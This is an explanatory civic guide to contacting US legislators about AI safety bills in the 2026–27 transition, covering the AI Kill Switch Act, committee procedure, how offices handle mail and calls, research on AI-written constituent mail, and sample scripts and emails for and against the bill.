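- Senator Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer for Senate majority leader, also wants a joint committee, along with mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies, as Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*, reported.
- Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) published a letter asking both candidates to consider a select committee within the Senate. John Hickenlooper also wants support for third-party evaluation and would consider banning AI that improves itself autonomously.
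- Senator Gallego's office's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee* lists hearings such a committee should hold, on subjects from national security to the effects on workers.
- House Democrats were preparing a select committee with the power to issue subpoenas, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

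Many select committees can investigate but cannot send bills to the floor. Either chamber can create one on its own, but a joint committee needs both chambers to agree. Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026) argues that the danger from AI systems that automate AI research is urgent enough to justify a joint one. The important question for a constituent requesting either kind is whether the committee could write legislation, because without that power the existing committees would still decide what happened to every bill.

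House members can also join the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Moran, the Kill Switch Act's Republican sponsor, is launching it with two Democrats, George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia. Newsweek describes it as the first congressional caucus focused specifically on the safety and security risks of advanced AI. A caucus is an informal group with no power over bills, so joining requires little of a member. Joining is therefore a weak test of commitment, but it is a reasonable first request to a member who has never spoken about AI. Members and their staff may also learn enough there to judge later bills.

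### What happens to these bills in January

Pending bills lapse when the 119th Congress ends at noon on 3 January 2027. A reintroduced bill gets a new number, and its sponsor has to collect cosponsors again. In the next Congress, H.R. 9917 could be an unrelated bill. The text of a reintroduced bill may also change, and Trahan's outline suggests that the FRONTIER Act's will.

Lieu still hopes to pass the Kill Switch Act before then. He told Bloomberg Government that "it can be done in a lame duck session", the period between an election and the start of the new Congress. That is unlikely, because less than a month is left and the bill is still in committee. His prospects should improve in January, when he becomes House Democratic caucus chair, the party's fourth-ranking post in the House.

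Until 3 January, a constituent can ask for a vote on H.R. 9917. After that, it is better to ask the legislator to become an original cosponsor of a new bill, which means signing on when the sponsor introduces it. If Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) is right, there will be many bills to choose from. Anyone using an older campaign page or template letter should look up the bill's new number on Congress.gov, the official website for federal legislation, and check that the bill still does what they want.

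### Four tests for choosing an ask

The first thing to check is whether the legislator has authority over the matter. A member of Congress cannot amend California's SB 53, and a California assembly member cannot vote on H.R. 9917. The same applies to agencies. Questions about shutting down models under the Kill Switch Act belong with DHS, while the FRONTIER Act gives its powers to the Commerce Department.

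The next step is to find out which committee has the bill and whether the legislator sits on it. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) reports that only one of the 28 members of the Senate Commerce Committee had cosponsored S. 2938. A constituent of any of the other 27 could ask for a step that would bring the bill closer to a committee vote. A constituent of a senator outside the committee could still ask for a cosponsorship, but it would probably matter less. Committee seats will change in January, so membership will need to be checked again then.

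The right request depends on the bill's stage, which trackers such as Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) show. A newly introduced bill needs cosponsors or a hearing, and one facing a committee markup may need an amendment. Asking a member to "vote for" a bill that no committee has taken up lets them make an easy promise, because the vote may never happen.

The right request also depends on the member's known position. Asking Lieu to cosponsor his own bill would be pointless, but a constituent could ask him to tighten its definition of loss of control. A member who opposes new regulation might still agree to question an agency. Party is only a rough guide to a member's position. The Miami Herald's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* describes a split between Democrats who prefer compromise and those who want sweeping rules. Republicans will also remain important.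 Hickenlooper expects Democrats to hold at most 56 Senate seats, at least four short of the 60 votes needed to end debate on most bills.

Applied together, the tests turn a general concern into a request like one of these:

| Concern | Legislator | Possible ask from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| No law ensures that a company can shut down a dangerous model | House member with no stated position | Become an original cosponsor of the new AI Kill Switch Act |
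| DHS could abuse its power to shut down models | Member of the House Homeland Security Committee | Amend the bill so that an order expires unless a court extends it |
| AI companies judge their own safety | House member who favours audits | Cosponsor the new FRONTIER Act if it keeps stronger state laws |
| The government may not know about serious incidents | Senator who is sceptical of new laws | Ask DHS in writing which AI incidents companies have told it about |
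| Federal approval would delay useful models | Any member | Vote against any bill that requires approval before release |

### Opponents use the same method

*Tell Congress*, a campaign page from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, opposes the GUARD Act, a child-safety bill. The digital-rights group says the bill would make every AI chatbot verify its users' ages, ban teenagers from many everyday tools and force companies to collect identity documents or biometric data. It argues that this would chill free speech and endanger privacy, and that the biggest AI companies would grow stronger because smaller developers could not survive the fines.

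On the page, the group asks visitors only to tell their representatives to oppose the bill. Visitors enter an address, and the tool finds the right members and offers a sample message. The group also suggests alternatives for lawmakers to pursue, including more transparency and comprehensive privacy protection. That gives a member who is reluctant to vote against a child-safety bill something else to support.

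A person could agree with all of this and still want audits of frontier developers, because the GUARD Act concerns who may use a chatbot and the FRONTIER Act concerns how companies manage catastrophic risk. The page gives an opponent's view of the GUARD Act, and Lieu's press release gives a sponsor's view of his bill. Anyone who plans to send either group's request should read the bill first.

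## Whom to contact, and what the office does with a message

Each person has only a few legislators to contact. Anyone living in one of the 50 states has one US representative and two US senators. They also have a state senator and at least one state representative, except that Nebraskans have only a state senator because their legislature has a single chamber. Residents of Washington, D.C., and the US territories have no US senators. They elect a House member who can introduce bills and vote in committee but cannot vote on whether the House passes a bill.

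Constituents can find their representative on House.gov by entering a ZIP code, plus a street address if the ZIP code spans more than one district. Senate.gov lists senators by state, and most state legislatures have their own search page. The Capitol switchboard, 202-224-3121, can connect a caller to any congressional office.

The people to contact may change when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. Some members are retiring or lost their seats in November. Several states, including Texas and California, also drew new House districts for the 2026 elections, so some residents will get a different representative even if their current one won re-election.

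A message sent to a departing member in December may never reach the successor. Ken Ward, who runs the House Digital Service, the chamber's in-house technology team, writes in *The Future of Constituent Engagement* (2025) that the companies storing constituents' records for House offices transfer those records to another member only with authorization. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Hackathon Report 2024* (2025) includes a proposal to let constituents choose what data the next office receives. Anyone who wrote in December should write again in the new year, using the bill's new number.

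### Why the sender's address matters

Members of Congress answer to the voters of their own district or state, and their offices give little weight to messages from anywhere else. *Legislative Mail Best Practices*, from Fireside, a company that sells correspondence systems to congressional offices, explains that an office's software accepts mail only from its own district unless the office decides otherwise. By custom, many offices forward an outsider's letter to the sender's own member or leave it unanswered.

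A committee chair's own constituents should certainly write to the chair, who controls hearings and committee votes. Everyone else will usually do better to ask their own representative to write to the chair, though people with relevant expertise can approach the committee's staff, who gather evidence from all over the country. Most chairs will change in January.

State legislators are the better choice when a request concerns state law, such as the narrow incident reporting in California's SB 53. They can also be easier to reach, though this varies widely by state. A member of New Hampshire's lower house represents about 3,400 people, while a California state senator represents nearly a million, more than a member of the U.S. House does. South Dakota's state senators have no full-time staff. One of them, Amber Hulse, uses AI for almost everything, including constituent email, according to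 The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*.

### What happens to an email

Suppose a constituent uses a House member's web form to ask the member to cosponsor the new version of the AI Kill Switch Act. The form asks for a name and home address, and software checks that the address is in the district. The message then enters a database called a correspondence management system.

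Junior employees, including interns, staff assistants and legislative correspondents, do most of the sorting. Staff assistants also answer the phones, and legislative correspondents draft replies. One of these employees tags the email with an issue, perhaps "artificial intelligence", and groups it with similar messages.

Some offices don't record which side a constituent is on. Abernathy's *Managing constituent correspondence* reports a survey of staff in 107 House offices in 2013 and 2014, in which 89% of offices tagged messages by issue but only 65% recorded the constituent's position. In the remaining third, an email supporting the Kill Switch Act and one opposing it could look identical in the records. Practice varies widely, and one representative told Abernathy that "there are 435 different ways it's done". The survey is also old and did not cover the Senate.

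If the office already has an approved reply on the subject, the legislative correspondent can send it the same day. If not, the correspondent or a legislative assistant who covers that policy area drafts one, and the legislative director or chief of staff approves it. Fireside recommends a two-week deadline and strongly advises leaving the member out of approvals, because members are too busy. A constituent may therefore receive a letter in the member's name that the member has never read, which is standard practice. The Congressional Management Foundation, a non-profit that trains congressional offices, advises new members to answer 85% of their mail with stock replies.

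When a constituent raises an unusual issue, or adds their own words to a campaign's email, many offices assign the message to a particular staffer, who adapts a stock reply or writes a new one. Fireside calls this slower route the "personalized response track". Constituents who want someone in the office to think about their request have good reason to aim for this track.

Most offices also circulate a summary called a mail report, usually once a week. In Abernathy's survey, 34% of offices listed every issue constituents raised, 49% listed only the top issues, and 17% listed none. Only nine offices said they counted messages for and against. About half of offices sent the report to the member, and more than three-quarters sent it to the chief of staff.

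If only five people write about AI in a week, the subject probably won't make a list of top issues. The member may still hear about it if a staffer finds one of the messages interesting enough to pass on, and about a quarter of offices quoted constituents in their reports. Several dozen messages in the same week have a better chance of making the list.

### What happens to a call

An intern or staff assistant usually answers the phone, asks for the caller's name and address, and notes the request. A call reaches a person immediately, but that person then has to type it into the database. In the offices Abernathy surveyed, this did not always happen:

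| Kind of contact | Share of House offices that recorded it, 2013–14 |
|---|---|
| Letters and emails | 95% |
| Phone calls | 79% |
| Personalized faxes | 65% |
| Form faxes | 56% |
| Facebook messages | 9% |
| Twitter messages | 6% |

A caller who wants to be sure of a written record can send a short email afterwards. Offices may well log more social media now than they did in 2014, but staff also cannot tell from a public post where its author lives.

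### How much mail Congress gets

Published figures for the volume of mail differ widely, partly because they count different things. Roll Call (2008) reported that Congress received 313 million emails in 2006, an average of about 11,000 a week for each of its 535 members. But David Price, a former congressman from North Carolina, put the average at about 1,600 calls, emails and letters on policy per week. An estimate for 2020 of 65,000 emails a year for the average House office, or about 1,250 a week, is much closer to Price's figure. The 2006 total presumably included a lot of spam and mail from outside members' districts.

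The only recent figure for phone calls comes from Beth Noveck, New Jersey's chief AI strategist. She told a House hearing in December 2025 that Congress gets more than 81 million calls a year, according to the transcript in the Committee on House Administration's *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress* (2026). That would be about 2,900 a week per member. She did not give a source.

The Congressional Management Foundation found that congressional offices' mail had grown by 200% to 1,000% in a decade while the number of people reading it barely changed, according to Roll Call's *Campus Notebook* (2011). A House member may employ no more than 18 permanent staff, who also read bills and help constituents solve problems with federal agencies.

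Form messages, which a campaign writes and many people send with little or no change, make up between two-thirds and 90% of incoming messages, according to estimates from 2024 or earlier. Staff can easily group thousands of them and send the same reply to all. Because the messages are nearly identical, each one gives the office little information beyond the fact that one more constituent clicked to send it.

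Even a large number of messages is a poor substitute for a poll. Michael Neblo, a political scientist at Ohio State University, told the December hearing that at most one in five people in a survey of 1,000 had contacted their representative in the past year. Most of those who had not were frustrated rather than apathetic, because they believed Congress listens only to organized interests and party activists.

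### When sending a message costs almost nothing

A large number of letters used to be good evidence that constituents cared, because each writer had spent time and money to send one. Email weakened that evidence long before chatbots did. Cluverius (2017), in *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness*, notes that generating 10,000 emails now costs a campaign about as much as generating 100. He argues that legislators have therefore stopped treating volume as a sign of public concern and rely instead on whether they trust the source.

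Cluverius tested this with a survey of state legislators. On prominent issues, the number of messages had no effect on how legislators responded. On less prominent ones, more messages made them respond less favourably. AI safety gets a lot of news coverage, but a technical bill about audits or incident reports may still count as less prominent, so many form emails could harm it. Because the result rests on survey answers rather than legislators' actions in office, it gives campaigners a reason for caution but doesn't prove that mass email backfires.

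Language models also make mass campaigns harder to spot, because they can make every message different. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received 21.7 million public comments on its internet rules. A campaign against net neutrality produced more than 8 million of them, and one college student who supported net neutrality used a script to submit another 7 million. The manipulation was easy to spot because only 6% of all the comments were unique.

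### Kreps and Kriner's experiment

Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University tested whether legislators could tell AI-written emails from human-written ones, in a field experiment they describe in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. In 2020 they had students write letters taking left-wing and right-wing positions on six issues, such as gun control and taxes, and used these letters to train GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to write similar ones. They then sent 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by the model, to about 7,200 state legislators and counted the replies.

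Legislators answered the AI-written emails only about 2 percentage points less often than the human-written ones. Reply rates were nearly identical on gun control and health care. On education, the AI-written emails got slightly more replies, though chance could explain that. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, their reply rate was only about 4 points lower.

A reply shows that an office took the sender for a real constituent, or at least didn't check, but not that the letter persuaded anybody. The experiment also involved state legislators, many of whom have no software to check addresses. But GPT-3 wrote far worse than current models do, so any gap due to writing quality is probably smaller today.

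Some legislators caught fakes. One AI-written email came from a "Rebecca Johnson" who claimed to be a single father. Other emails lacked details about the district. A few legislators represent so few people that they could recognize a false name. Current models rarely write emails that contradict the sender's name, but they still can't accurately describe a sender's street or workplace unless the sender provides the details.

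Kreps and Kriner suggested that offices might use software to detect AI-written text, and cited research in which it was nearly 90% accurate. But if 200 of 1,000 messages were AI-written and a detector was right 90% of the time for both kinds, it would flag 180 of those messages and 80 that people wrote themselves, so almost a third of the flagged messages would be human-written. Even a correct flag would not show that the sender was insincere, because a constituent with poor English may use a chatbot to express a view they really hold.

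### Floods of AI-written submissions

The broadest evidence on what happens next comes from outside legislatures. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) defines agentic flooding as a surge in the number or complexity of requests, caused by AI agents, that substantially strains a government service. It counts ordinary chatbots with tools such as web search as agents. Starting with 2,288 candidate services in 12 countries, the study found 84 potential cases in 11 jurisdictions. Each case needed a plausible way for AI to make requests easier to submit, evidence that demand had changed, and an official or reputable outside source who attributed the change to AI.

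Government officials blamed AI in 58 of the 84 cases. In 87% of cases, people used AI to generate text with little effort, and they almost always submitted it themselves. Requests became longer or more complex in 90% of cases and more numerous in 60%. Some letters to German social courts ran to over 4,000 pages. Most senders were ordinary people acting in good faith.

The paper cannot show how much of any surge AI caused, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT came out. It may also miss many cases, because officials notice odd prose more easily than a few thousand extra forms.

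Public consultations are the closest parallel to a legislator's inbox. Officials in Germany and Japan dismissed some consultation responses in batches, and Japanese authorities also blocked submissions from certain internet addresses. Schmitz and colleagues expect more governments to respond with fees, caps or in-person requirements because these are quick to introduce, but warn that they mostly deter people who are poor or less comfortable with technology.

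Legislators' offices are starting to see the same thing. About half the emails to one Labour MP's office in Britain now involve AI in some form, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Generated Correspondence Adds to UK Public Bodies’ Workload* (2026). Congress already checks senders' addresses, which stops most mass mailings that are foreign or careless. The check would not stop a campaign that signed its messages with real names and addresses copied from a voter list.

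If offices stop trusting written messages, they will probably pay more attention to people they can see or hear. Kreps and Kriner recommend polls and town meetings. Neblo runs online town halls for a random sample of constituents, so campaigns can't easily fill them with supporters. Phone calls may remain useful for a while, but AI voice agents can make those too.

### How offices use AI on their side

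In December 2025, Ward said AI was already helping House offices draft stock replies, but described sorting mail with it as a future use. By August 2026, some congressional staff were also using it to sort constituent mail, the Inquirer reported. The House had bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and about half were in use. More tools are likely to follow, because in April the House approved money for a project to connect outside software to members' constituent data (Committee on House Administration, *Subcommittee on Modernization and Innovation's Request for Constituent Engagement Innovation Project Funding*, 2026).

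House guidance forbids staff to put constituents' personal information into a chatbot. But most staffers interviewed for the Inquirer's article said they did not know the rules, and nobody could name a case where they had been enforced. Constituents may therefore want to leave out medical or financial details that their request doesn't need.

AI sorting could make the records more accurate. *The Future of Constituent Engagement* (Wilson, 2025) reports that Brazil's Chamber of Deputies uses software to group tens of thousands of public comments by argument. A similar tool in Congress could record whether constituents support or oppose a bill. A third of offices in Abernathy's survey did not record this. But staff might read only the summary, and the software might file an unusual argument under a common one.

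RadicalxChange's *Building the Canals Before the Flood* goes further and proposes ignoring the volume of messages altogether. The group, which promotes new democratic methods, wants five to ten volunteer House offices to try software that looks for positions shared by people who otherwise disagree. Ten thousand letters making the same point would count as one view. This would make it pointless to flood an office with letters, but it would also discard useful information, because a representative should know if 10,000 real constituents want a bill to pass.

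### Using AI to draft a sincere message

A constituent who writes an email with a chatbot's help still passes the address check, and nothing in the process described above would reject the message for that reason. The bigger risk is that people who ask a model for "a letter supporting AI safety" will get similar letters, which a busy staffer or a sorting program may treat as another form campaign. Such letters also tend to lack the local details that legislators in Kreps and Kriner's experiment looked for.

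Senders are safer writing down their reasons first and then having the model correct or shorten them. They should then check every fact, particularly the bill number, because congressional staff have found that chatbots sometimes invent bills. A model can also easily expand three sentences into three pages, and the extra length doesn't help the sender in an office that handles 1,600 messages a week.

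## How to call, write to and meet a legislator

A first call takes about ten minutes, most of it preparation. A good email takes about half an hour, and a meeting takes several hours spread over a month or more. For each, a constituent needs one request, one personal reason and one fact the office can check.

The examples below follow Denise Kowal, who manages the computer network at a county hospital in Ashby, Ohio. Denise, Ashby and her House member, Representative Marsh, are invented, but the AI Kill Switch Act is real. The examples are set in mid-January 2027, when the old bill, H.R. 9917, has lapsed and Representative Ted Lieu has not yet introduced a new version. Denise wants Marsh to become an original cosponsor of the new version.

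### Making a call

Denise writes down her ask and looks up the number of Marsh's Washington office, which handles policy. The advice in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Calling your legislator* is to ask for the aide who covers the issue. If the aide is busy, she can give the same message to whoever answers:

> Hello, my name is Denise Kowal, and I live in Ashby, ZIP code 43999. I'm asking Representative Marsh to become an original cosponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act when Representative Lieu reintroduces it. It was H.R. 9917 in the last Congress. I manage the network at the county hospital. When ransomware hit us, we limited the damage by disconnecting infected machines, and I want AI companies to be able to shut down their systems just as quickly. Could you please send me the representative's position in writing? Thank you for your help.

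This takes about 40 seconds. Denise gives her town and ZIP code first because the office needs to know she lives in the district. She makes her request before giving her reason so that the person answering can record it even if the call is cut short. She doesn't try to win an argument, since an intern cannot change the member's position. The intern will probably thank her and promise to pass the message on.

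A caller who reaches voicemail should add her full street address to the message and spell her surname. Staff check voicemail daily and count it like a live call, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of 5 Calls, a service that gives people phone numbers and scripts for contacting Congress. If the Washington line is busy, a district office can take the message.

5 Calls' *Why calling works* describes calling as "by far the most effective way" to reach a member before they take a public position. 5 Calls runs a calling service, so it has an interest in saying so, and in Abernathy's old survey more House offices recorded emails than phone calls. The clearest advantage of a call is that staff can count it the same day, which matters if a vote is coming that week. If no vote is scheduled, an email is probably just as good and leaves a written record.

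### Writing an email

The contact form on a member's website is usually the best way to send an email, because it collects the address the office needs. Denise picks the topic closest to technology and keeps a copy of her text. Paper letters are slower, partly because security staff may hold them for inspection.

Her subject line is "Please cosponsor the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917 in the last Congress)". The email is about 150 words long:

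> Dear Representative Marsh,
>
> Please become an original cosponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, which was H.R. 9917 in the last Congress.
>
> I live in Ashby and manage the computer network at the county hospital. In 2024, ransomware got into our system overnight. We kept it from reaching the intensive care unit because we could disconnect the infected machines. I want AI companies to be able to stop a dangerous model just as quickly.
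>
> Some business owners here worry about new AI rules. H.R. 9917 applied only to companies that earned at least $500 million a year from the AI technology it covered, so local firms would not have had to comply.
>
> Will you cosponsor the new bill? If you have doubts about it, please tell me what they are. I would appreciate a written reply.
>
> Sincerely,
> Denise Kowal
> 418 Walnut Street, Ashby, Ohio 43999

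A staffer can sort this email after reading one sentence. The second paragraph tells a personal story that no campaign could have written for the sender, and it is about the bill's main requirement, the ability to shut a system down. A personal story about a chatbot giving bad homework help would not support this bill.

Denise took her fact from the bill because a staffer can check it there in a minute. She left out the more dramatic Hugging Face attack because a staffer who knew the bill could have replied that it excluded incidents in structured testing.

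Evidence matters most when the reader disagrees. *Ask the expert* (Bergan, 2023) describes an experiment in which elected local officials rated the writer of an email about the minimum wage. Officials who disagreed with the writer tended to assume the writer understood the issue poorly. Citing a study reduced this tendency more than claiming to have "read a lot about" the subject.

Denise ends her email by asking for the legislator's position, so a stock letter thanking her for her interest would not answer her question. She sends it from a personal account because she is not speaking for the hospital. Public employees in particular should check their employer's rules before they mention their job.

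### The same email from an opponent

Suppose Denise had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same experience. Her subject line would be "Please do not cosponsor the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917 in the last Congress)", and she could write:

> Dear Representative Marsh,
>
> Please decline to cosponsor the AI Kill Switch Act, which was H.R. 9917 in the last Congress.
>
> I live in Ashby and manage the computer network at the county hospital. In 2024, ransomware shut down our records system, and nurses worked from paper charts for nine days. Our doctors now rely on an AI model to summarize patient records. If the government ordered its developer to shut it down, we could lose it in the middle of a shift.
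>
> Under H.R. 9917, a company had to obey a shutdown order even while it was asking the Department of Homeland Security to reconsider. I would rather have a judge approve an order like that first.
>
> Will you stay off the new bill? If you plan to support it, please tell me why. I would appreciate a written reply.
>
> Sincerely,
> Denise Kowal
> 418 Walnut Street, Ashby, Ohio 43999

Denise can still check whether her request was met, because Congress.gov lists every bill's cosponsors. She objects to one power in the bill and suggests a change, which gives Marsh an option between supporting the bill and ignoring the problem. She also avoids exaggerations, such as one critic's claim that the government could shut down AI "on a whim".

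A staffer could still point to the bill's provision on critical infrastructure, and Denise could fairly reply that the department only had to consider that risk. She should know about the provision before she sends the email, just as a supporter should know about the exclusion for testing.

### Arranging a meeting

Denise first looks for a meeting request form on Marsh's website. If there isn't one, she calls the Washington office and asks for the scheduler or the legislative assistant who covers technology. She says she is a constituent and explains what she wants to discuss, who is coming and which dates would work. In Roll Call's *Report Outlines Constituent Meeting Do’s and Don’ts* (2014), a House scheduler called being a constituent the "number one factor" in getting a meeting.

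A constituent should request a meeting about a month ahead. In surveys from 2010 to 2013 for the Congressional Management Foundation's *Face-to-Face with Congress*, 93% of House schedulers wanted requests to meet lawmakers two to four weeks in advance. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, suggests in its *US Lobbying Guide* allowing four to six weeks and calling the office if it hasn't replied after two.

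PauseAI prefers online meetings with Washington staff to in-person meetings with district staff, because district offices mainly help constituents with federal agencies. But 71% of House chiefs of staff in the foundation's surveys had no preference between Washington and the district. Location probably matters less when the member attends. When only staff attend, Denise should ask for whoever handles AI policy, even if that means a video call.

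Two or three people are enough for a meeting, according to the League of Women Voters' *Best Practices for Meeting with Members of Congress* (2025), and they should agree beforehand who will introduce the group, who will make the request and who will take notes. Denise might bring a doctor from Ashby to describe what happens to patients when computers fail. If the office has no time for a meeting, she can leave a short note with her contact details at the front desk.

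Preparation takes an hour or two. Denise reads Marsh's past statements on AI, looks up Marsh's committees, and rereads the bill. WWF's *What to Expect When Meeting Members of Congress & Staff*, a set of slides by the Congressional Management Foundation, reports that only 12% of congressional staff called the typical constituent they met "very prepared". Most often met visitors who didn't know the member's committees (78% of staff) or record on the issue (87%).

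### What happens at the meeting

Denise will almost certainly meet a staffer rather than Marsh, as the American Historical Association's *Congressional Meetings 101* (2026) warns. That is normal, and the staffer may know more about the bill than Marsh does. In Washington, she should bring photo identification and allow time for security. The meeting may take place in a hallway or cafeteria where others can overhear, according to *Tips for Visiting Congressional Representatives* (2026), a guide from the communications workers' union CWA. Denise should therefore not describe any current weaknesses in her hospital's network.

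| Part of the meeting | In 15 minutes | In 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Introductions, starting with where each visitor lives | 2 | 5 |
| The ask and the personal reason | 4 | 7 |
| The staffer's questions | 5 | 10 |
| Questions about the member's position | 2 | 5 |
| The ask again, the next step and the one-page summary | 2 | 3 |

Making the request in the first five minutes of a meeting is safer than waiting, because votes and other visitors often cut meetings short. PauseAI's sample agenda, though, puts the request 15 minutes into a half-hour meeting. In KQED's *How Can I Call My Representative?*, Seth Morrison, an organizer with the activist group Jewish Voice for Peace, suggests planning 15 minutes of material for a 20-minute slot.

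The staffer may well ask whether the bill would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. An honest answer is "Probably not as written, and I would support an amendment to fix that." If Denise doesn't know an answer, she should say so and send it later, which also gives her a reason to write again. A wrong guess could embarrass a staffer who repeats it to Marsh.

Staffers rarely commit a member to anything on the spot. Denise can still ask what Marsh thinks of the bill, what information would help, and when to check back. She should leave with the staffer's name and email address.

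She also leaves one sheet of paper with the bill's name and old number, her request, her contact details, two facts with their sources and a sentence about Ashby. In the foundation's surveys, 94% of House chiefs of staff found a one- or two-page summary helpful, but only 18% said the same of a document of five pages or more.

Within 24 hours of the meeting, she emails her thanks, repeats her request and attaches the summary. Two weeks later she writes again to ask whether Marsh has decided. If a committee takes up the bill, she can ask for another meeting, because there will be something new to discuss.

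### Asking a question in public

Members also answer questions at town halls, which are open meetings with constituents held in person or online. Attending one takes an evening. Members announce town halls on their websites and in newsletters, and anyone who can't find one can ask the office to hold one.

In Roll Call's *How Citizens Can Influence Congress at Town Hall Meetings* (2015), someone who attended about 100 town halls advises going early to meet the staff. A senior staffer from the district or state is usually there. Denise can introduce herself, hand over her one-page summary and find out how the member will take questions.

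A constituent's question at a public meeting should fit into about 15 seconds: "I manage the network at the county hospital in Ashby. Will you cosponsor the AI Kill Switch Act, and if not, what would you change?" Asking what the member would change makes it harder to answer with a general remark about taking AI seriously. Long speeches annoy the rest of the audience and let the member choose which part to answer.

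The advantage of a public answer over a private letter is that other people hear it. Denise should write down the answer and the date and send them to the staffer she met, with thanks if Marsh agreed or a short follow-up question if not. Morrison suggests bringing ten people. They will make a stronger impression if they ask different questions than if they all read out the same one.

In a 2025 survey of 1,001 American adults, reported in Neblo's testimony to the House, respondents rated town halls the most effective way to engage with members of Congress. The survey measured public opinion, not whether town halls change members' minds.

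### Tools that find the office and draft the message

Several organizations will do part of this work. Users of 5 Calls make the call themselves. PauseAI's *Email Builder* and ControlAI's *Write to your representative* provide text that people send from their own accounts. The Future of Life Institute's *Contact your Legislators* and the Center for AI Safety's *Reach Your Officials About AI* send an email on the user's behalf. ControlAI's *Mail your Congress Members* prints and mails a letter. Resistbot, which most people use by text message, delivers letters electronically, by fax or by mail.

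| Tool | What it sends | Can the user change the text? | Personal data | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Calls | Nothing; it provides a phone number and a script | Yes, by saying something else | ZIP code or address | Progressive; supports the AI Kill Switch Act and a superintelligence ban |
| ControlAI | A template email that the user sends, or a printed letter that ControlAI posts | Email: yes. Letter: ControlAI generates it | Email: none to get the text. Letter: address | A worldwide ban on superintelligence |
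| Future of Life Institute | An email to the user's House member and senators | Yes | Contact details, including an email address for replies | Against unsafe AI development |
| Center for AI Safety | An email to the federal or state offices that the user selects | Yes | ZIP code and email address; home address for state legislators | Action on AI risks, with topics the user selects |
| Resistbot | The user's own letter, an AI draft or a petition | Yes for the user's own letter and the AI draft; a petition has a set text | Address, and a phone number if used by text | Depends on who wrote the campaign |
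| PauseAI | A template email that the user sends | Yes | None to get the text | A treaty with a way to pause dangerous training |

The Center for AI Safety's form is probably the most flexible for anyone willing to rewrite the draft, because it can also reach state legislators. A tool that sends the email itself saves a few minutes, but users should check that the final message includes their home address. The Future of Life Institute forwards any replies from legislators to the user.

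A user who copies a template into the legislator's own web form gives personal data only to that legislator's office. Sending a message through an advocacy group's site also gives data to the group. The Electronic Frontier Foundation says on its page against the GUARD Act that it needs a full address to identify the user's district but doesn't store the address unless the user is logged in. It helps to look for a similar statement before entering an address on another site. According to Apple's listing, the 5 Calls app may collect location and usage data not linked to the user's identity.

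The groups' positions differ. 5 Calls says in *About us* that its scripts express "a progressive position", so a conservative who supports the Kill Switch Act might prefer to write their own. ControlAI wants a global ban on superintelligence but does not support moratoriums on data centres. Resistbot's *No More Blank Checks for AI*, a petition from October 2026, asks for both the ban and a moratorium in a single letter, so someone who agrees only with ControlAI would have to send a different one.

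None of these six tools provides a letter against AI safety rules. Opponents don't need a special tool, as the example above shows, because they can use a member's web form.

Resistbot can also use AI to draft a letter from a few notes. Users reply with changes until they are satisfied, and can then turn the letter into a campaign for others to sign, according to Resistbot's *Introducing the AI Writer* (2023). This may help people who would otherwise write nothing. But LegBranch's *Staff perspectives on the state of constituent correspondence in the U.S. Congress* reports that staff have become less interested in digital messages as low-effort tools have spread, so the draft should keep the writer's own details.

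### Petitions, ballot measures and formal comments

#### Petitions

A petition can show that many people agree on a single text, and it gives the organizer a list of supporters to contact later. It can also reach officials whom most signers don't elect. For example, the youth-led group Design It For Us addresses its petition for AI safety standards to the leaders of Congress. But no law requires Congress to respond to a petition, however many people sign it.

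The number of signers also depends on promotion. Resistbot lets supporters pay to promote a petition by text message, at an estimated $10 for 160 people. *No More Blank Checks for AI* had 86 signers. A reporter might ignore that number, but a representative's office would probably notice if all 86 lived in its district.

#### Ballot measures

In about half the states, citizens can bring a proposed law or constitutional amendment to a statewide vote without persuading legislators, if they collect enough signatures. In Ohio, the legislature must first consider a proposed law once supporters collect signatures equal to 3% of the votes cast in the last election for governor. If legislators don't pass it within four months, supporters can collect the same number again to put it on the ballot.

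A ballot measure costs far more than writing an email. It works better for a question voters can easily judge, such as whether they want a data centre nearby, than for AI audits, which would need pages of definitions. In some states, including California, the legislature generally cannot amend a law that voters passed unless the measure allows it, which is a serious drawback when definitions can go out of date within months. The US has no national ballot measures, and SB 53 rules out local ones on catastrophic risk in California.

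#### Formal comments

When a federal agency wants to make a binding rule, it usually has to publish a draft and accept public comments, often for 30 to 60 days. People can comment on Regulations.gov wherever they live. Unlike a congressional office, which has no duty to answer a letter, the agency must respond to significant points when it issues the final rule, and a court can strike the rule down if the agency ignored an important one.

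The content of comments matters much more than their number. In written testimony to the Committee on House Administration, Beth Noveck recommends asking people for evidence about particular provisions rather than for their general opinions. She bases this partly on a project in which members of the public helped patent examiners find earlier inventions.

If Congress passed a new Kill Switch Act, the Department of Homeland Security would have to write rules on shutdown orders. Denise could then tell officials how long her hospital needs to switch to paper charts, and ask for that much notice. They could use that figure, which a form letter would be unlikely to include. By contrast, the public had no draft of the administration's secret testing framework to comment on.

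### Common mistakes

In the Congressional Management Foundation's slides, 84% of staff said they often met constituents who raised too many topics and 81% often met ones who made vague requests, but only 23% often met rude ones. The slides are old, but campaigns still make the same mistakes.

In its September 2026 script, *Demand Federal Regulation of AI*, 5 Calls lists six requests, ranging from banning superintelligence to examining data centres' water use, and tells callers to choose up to three. Later that month a Resistbot user copied all six into one petition, *Push for congressional regulation of AI*. An office that supports one request and opposes another cannot easily record what the signers want.

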